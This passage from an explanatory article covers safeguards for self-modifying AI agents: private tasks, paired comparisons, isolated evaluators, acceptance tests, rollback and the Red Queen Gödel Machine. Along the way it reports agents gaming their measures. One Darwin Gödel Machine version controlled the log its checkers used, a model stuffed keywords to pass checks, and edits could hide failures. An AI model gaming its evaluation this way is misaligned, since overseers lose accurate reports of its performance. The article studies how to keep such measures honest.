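The scoring patch made the evaluation more accurate, but it probably also raised the agent's score by saving the results of the other test cases. For the same reason, the loop could have kept a patch that raised the score by hiding failures.

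## Keeping a measure outside the optimisation loop

Only someone who read AIDE²'s scoring patch could tell that it repaired the script instead of hiding failures. Safeguards for self-modifying agents are meant to provide this kind of evidence, which the optimisation loop has not selected for. Each safeguard removes one dependence between the agent and its measure, but it has a drawback and leaves other dependences in place.

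### Private and renewed tasks

If an evaluator keeps test tasks private, developers can't train on them and agents can't find the answers online. The scores can still leak information, as they did to the contestant who combined random lists by majority vote without ever seeing an answer. Privacy also makes a test harder to correct. Outsiders can search a public benchmark for faults, as the Berkeley team did with BenchJack, but they have to trust the owner of a private one. An evaluator who tests a commercial model through its maker's online service also sends the maker the tasks on the first run.

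Regularly replacing the tasks makes the first test on each new set independent of all earlier selection, because errors in newly written tasks cannot have influenced versions of the agent that already exist. However, the new tasks may be easier or harder. Recht and colleagues moved average scores by 14 points just by changing how they selected photographs. To measure progress, an evaluator therefore has to keep the earlier version of the agent and run it on the new tasks too. Replacing the tasks also doesn't remove flaws in how people produce them, as SWE-bench Pro showed.

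### The price of a fresh measurement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an edit has raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 52%, and tests the two versions on separate samples of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

independent tasks. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many tasks. With 500 tasks per version, as many as SWE-bench Verified contains, the smallest rise that a developer could detect this reliably is about nine points.

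A *paired comparison* gives both versions the same tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, then say nothing about which is better, and differences in difficulty between two samples no longer matter. If the new version fixes a share b of the tasks and breaks a share c, the gain is b − c, and the developer needs about

n = 7.84 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

tasks. The table applies this to the same two-point rise.

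| Tasks with different results | Fixed | Broken | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the two versions' results are unrelated) | 26% | 24% | 9,800 |
| 20% | 11% | 9% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 2,000 |
| 4% | 3% | 1% | 780 |

Small edits to an agent usually leave most results unchanged, so comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Some results will differ even between two runs of the same agent, because language models' outputs are partly random. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise without using up new tasks.

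Pairing makes a comparison more precise but not more independent. If an edit was made in response to failures on certain tasks, a paired test on those tasks precisely estimates a gain that may not carry over to others.

### An evaluator the agent cannot reach

An evaluator can run in a separate environment, keep the answers there and return only a result. An agent with no read or write access to that environment cannot copy the answers from it or change the scoring code. The evaluator also has to collect its own observations. For example, version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine could not see the functions that checked it, but it controlled the log they relied on.

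Separation requires the developer to do extra computing and engineering for every task. It prevents the agent from making useful repairs like the one in AIDE², although the agent can still report a fault for a person to fix. It also does not correct a metric that was wrong from the start. For example, the model that filled its answer about a flower shop with required keywords passed the checks even though it could not alter the checking programs.

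### Acceptance tests that look for damage

An acceptance test that checks only whether the overall score rose will approve edits that fix many tasks and break nearly as many. *SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for agents that revise a written skill. An edit must fix more cases than it breaks, and the share it breaks must stay below a set limit. With a 5% limit, an edit that fixes 12 of 100 cases and breaks nine would fail, despite its net gain of three.

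SkillBoost did well on held-out tasks, including some where other methods made results worse. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 50.7% without a skill, 31.3% with SkillOpt's skill and 53.0% with SkillBoost's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit on broken cases, because SkillBoost also diagnoses failures differently and picks the best of several candidate edits. SkillBoost tests edits on the same tasks whose failures suggested them, so the resulting score is not an independent measure. A useless edit can also pass by luck. If each of four useless candidates has an even chance of a net gain, at least one will show a gain 94% of the time, and only the limit could then prevent its acceptance.

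Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, put the decision outside the agent. Their agent writes rules for itself after a failure, but it cannot edit the evaluator, the stored test cases or the program that decides which rules persist. That program takes these steps:

1. It replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure, this time with the new rule in force.
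2. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are sessions that scored well on at least one measure.
3. It keeps the rule if the targeted measure rises by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failed session, and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

In 16 runs, with four models on three families of benchmark, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program kept 1,244. It rejected 383 of the others because of their replay results. Of these 383 rules, 211 (55%) had improved performance on the failure that prompted them but damaged protected behaviour. Testing only the original failure would have led the program to accept all 211.

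The true number of harmful rules could be higher, because two protected cases will miss most side effects. It could also be lower, because the program compares each replay with the original session instead of with a second run without the rule. It picked the failed sessions for their low scores and the protected cases for their high ones, so chance alone would tend to raise the failed sessions' scores on replay and lower the protected cases' scores. Five sessions with four measures each also give 20 opportunities for a random fall. If each fall had an independent 5% chance, the program would reject a harmless rule 64% of the time. Replaying the same sessions without the rule would show how many of the 211 were false alarms.

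When the program could not replay sessions, it watched the next three sessions to see whether the failure returned. This weaker test has no protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, where it was the only test available, it rejected no rules in four runs.

Agents with the harness scored higher on average than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance. In the largest comparison, on 166 shared tasks, the average rose from 0.701 to 0.723, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.040 for the gain. Pairing, partial credit and four attempts per task made a two-point difference detectable with far fewer than 9,800 tasks. But Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every proposed rule, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the acceptance test. Running agents with the harness also cost 72% more and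 took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### Conditions for reliable adoption

How much must an edit gain on failed tasks to make up for the damage it might do elsewhere? Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a sufficient condition. Let Z be the share of user tasks that the current agent fails. Let L be Z times the edit's average gain on those tasks, and let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that the agent handled successfully. Then

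change in expected reward ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D,

and the edit is certain to be an improvement if L is greater than (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and an edit raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.15, so that L is 0.06. If D is 0.05, the edit can lose at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 on the other tasks, which leaves an overall gain of at least 0.03. If D is 0.12, the possible loss is 0.072, which is more than L, so an overall gain is no longer guaranteed. The edit may still be an improvement, since D counts gains as well as losses. A limit on KL divergence could provide the same guarantee, but it would also rule out edits that change an agent's wording without affecting its success.

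A developer must estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks and subtract a margin for error. Cai and colleagues require fresh runs of both versions on the sampled tasks, which avoids the bias of comparing a replay with a session picked for its score. They also require new data after every adoption, because the new version fails on different tasks from the old one and the old data have already helped to select it.

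These precautions make the test reject many good edits. In an experiment on data-analysis programming, a model attempted 288 edits, and the acceptance test, which used 48 tasks, approved two. In a later evaluation with repeated runs on other tasks, about a third of the 288 appeared to meet the researchers' target. The target was loose, requiring an L of only 0.05 and allowing a D of up to 0.5. An edit at those limits would be certain to help only if the agent failed more than 90% of its tasks. Testing also takes more runs as an agent improves, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the inverse of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

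The guarantee assumes that the tasks users bring do not depend on the agent, but people may give harder work to an agent that has improved. To correct for this, Cai and colleagues measure the total variation distance between the old and new mix of tasks, which is roughly the proportion of tasks that changes, and subtract it from the guaranteed gain. In the example, the guaranteed gain of 0.03 vanishes if 3% of the tasks change. To use the correction, the developer needs an upper limit on this shift before adopting the edit, and therefore before seeing how users respond.

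### Testing, reading and undoing accumulated edits

Approving edits one at a time doesn't test how they work together. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.6 Luna ran on AppWorld, a benchmark of long tasks in apps. The agent scored 0.017 higher than the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks but 0.016 lower in the last quarter, by which time its active rules had grown from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the acceptance test on its own, but the number of pairs that could interact had grown from 78 to 2,415. The rules may have conflicted, or their text may have distracted the model.

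Tayebati and colleagues reported such trends for five runs, and only this one showed a clear decline. At least one of five runs would show a trend this strong by chance about 10% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

A separate check replayed stored cases under the whole set of rules, but it did not prevent the decline. It covered only sessions that had once gone wrong and flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas this decline was small and spread over many tasks. A periodic test of the whole agent therefore needs to average scores over a broad sample of tasks. It should also compare the current version with a fixed early one. If each version were compared only with its predecessor and allowed to score up to 0.01 lower, 20 edits could lower the score by 0.2 without any of them failing.

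After finding a decline, the developer still has to find its cause. If one of 20 edits is responsible, the developer can identify it in about five comparisons by testing the version halfway through and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. But each comparison may take thousands of tasks, and sometimes no single edit caused the decline.

Rollback avoids this search. Restoring an earlier version removes harmful edits even if nobody has identified them, though it also removes useful ones. Rollback cannot reverse refunds the agent has paid or recall messages it has sent. If a developer restores the archived version with the highest score, luck will have inflated that score, as it did the best guesser's.

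Reading the edits gives evidence that doesn't depend on the score. Cai and colleagues mention MOSS, a system that rewrites the code of agents in everyday use. It asks the user to approve each update and can restore the old version if the new one fails basic health checks. Review takes time, and reviewers make mistakes. An auditor that catches 75% of tampered edits, about the rate of the one that examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, would catch three out of three only 42% of the time. Even a reviewer who judged each edit correctly could miss harm that arises from the combination of 70 individually sensible rules.

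### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

These safeguards mostly try to keep the evaluator fixed, but an agent can outgrow a fixed evaluator, and some kinds of work have no benchmark at all. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a self-modifying system that improves its evaluators during the run. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. When the task is to write scientific papers, the system works as follows:

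1. It freezes one automated reviewer for a period called an *epoch*. Every writing agent in that epoch faces the same reviewer.
2. Meanwhile, it edits the code that writers and reviewers share, which produces new writers and also challengers to the reviewer.
3. It scores the reviewers on fixed ground truth, a set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
4. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger takes over if it beats the current reviewer on that set.
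5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It rescores earlier agents only when the search returns to them.

The comparison in step 4 uses a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of each reviewer's plausible accuracy. A reviewer that judged 80 of 100 papers correctly gets about 73%, so it ranks above one that judged 17 of 20 correctly, which gets about 67% despite its higher raw score.

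If the old scores were not erased, agents that had scored well with the old reviewer would keep their advantage. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking of agents. Rescoring means repeating evaluations, so the system replaces reviewers less and less often. In the code Iacob and colleagues published in a blog post, the gap between replacements doubles each time. Over 1,000 evaluations, replacing the reviewer after evaluations 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 would require at most 1,023 repeated evaluations. Replacing it after every evaluation could require about 500,000.

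The table compares the best agents with those from a similar search whose evaluators never changed.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering), held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (programming in several languages), held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers accepted by automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
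| Mathematical proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

On the two programming benchmarks, ordinary software tests guided the search, with a code reviewer as an additional signal. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of replacing reviewers from the benefit of having a reviewer at all. The DeepSWE percentages are consistent with a test of 56 tasks. If so, the lead was four tasks, which could be due to chance.

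The best paper writer and the best prover came from searches four to five times as long as the baseline's. Searches about as extensive as the baseline's produced a paper writer with an acceptance rate of 38.8%, still far above the baseline, but a prover whose average proof grade was no higher than the baseline's 3.73.

Automated judges scored the papers and proofs, and one judge on each panel came from the Red Queen system itself. Without that judge, the acceptance rate for papers still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. But the strictest judge accepted only 5% of the new papers, up from 1%, and no human reviewed any of them. For the proofs, the system's prover scored 4.33 with all three judges, and a prover designed by people scored 4.07. Without the system's own judge, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the system's lead depended on a judge that came from the same search as its prover.

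The system can also train reviewers against a known bias. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones. But people had accepted half of those human-written papers, so the two rates were similar partly because the reviewer was too strict with human work.

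Judging every challenger on the same ground truth prevents drift, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in the blog post that it also selects reviewers only for qualities the ground truth captures. They suggest keeping the ground truth as a guardrail and adding richer goals, such as the one about generated papers. The evaluators could then learn distinctions that the ground truth lacks, but nobody could use the ground truth to check whether those distinctions were right.

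### The regress of evaluators

Human decisions about papers are themselves a proxy for good research. The Red Queen system uses these decisions to select reviewers, then uses a reviewer's verdicts to select writers, so errors in the decisions can affect which writers it selects. An outside test could reveal some of these errors. But if developers acted on its results often enough, they would be optimising for that test too, and it would need its own independent check.

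Keeping the test secret slows this regress but doesn't stop it. Suppose a hidden test of 1,000 tasks is used only to approve or reject new versions, and the loop learns nothing else about the tasks. After 20 decisions, the final version is one of at most 2^20 that the loop could have produced. The bound for fixed questions guarantees, with 95% confidence, that this version's test score is within 9.4 points of its true performance. For a version chosen without the test, the margin would be 4.3 points. After 200 decisions, it grows to 27 points. These are worst cases, and the errors in practice may be much smaller.

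The number of vetoes matters more than the number of consultations. If the developer sets a limit of three vetoes in advance, 200 decisions can follow only about 1.3 million patterns, and the guarantee is again about 9.4 points. Thresholdout and the Ladder rely on the same principle. But a test with only three vetoes leaves nearly every decision to the metric it is supposed to check.

A test that developers use once, after development has ended, avoids the regress. It can inform a buyer or a regulator, but developers cannot use it to improve the agent without making it part of the loop. When tests are rare, damage can also accumulate between them.

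Using new tasks for each comparison restores the measure's independence, but twenty comparisons to detect a two-point gain would take 392,000 tasks if the two versions ran on separate tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce this to about 40,000 if their results differed on 10% of tasks. Adding more tasks doesn't remove an error that they all share, such as software tests that never check whether code is easy to maintain.

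An evaluator needs a different kind of evidence to find shared errors. A software company could compare test scores with engineers' opinions of the code and with the faults that customers report over the following months. An edit that exploits a weak test is unlikely to also reduce customer complaints. This evidence is slow and expensive to collect, and hard to trace to a single edit. It can also become a target once the loop uses it to choose which edits to keep. The simulated service agent learned from a customer's high rating to associate refunds with success. If a loop keeps only the edits that engineers approve, it will more often keep edits with persuasive descriptions, whether or not those descriptions are accurate.
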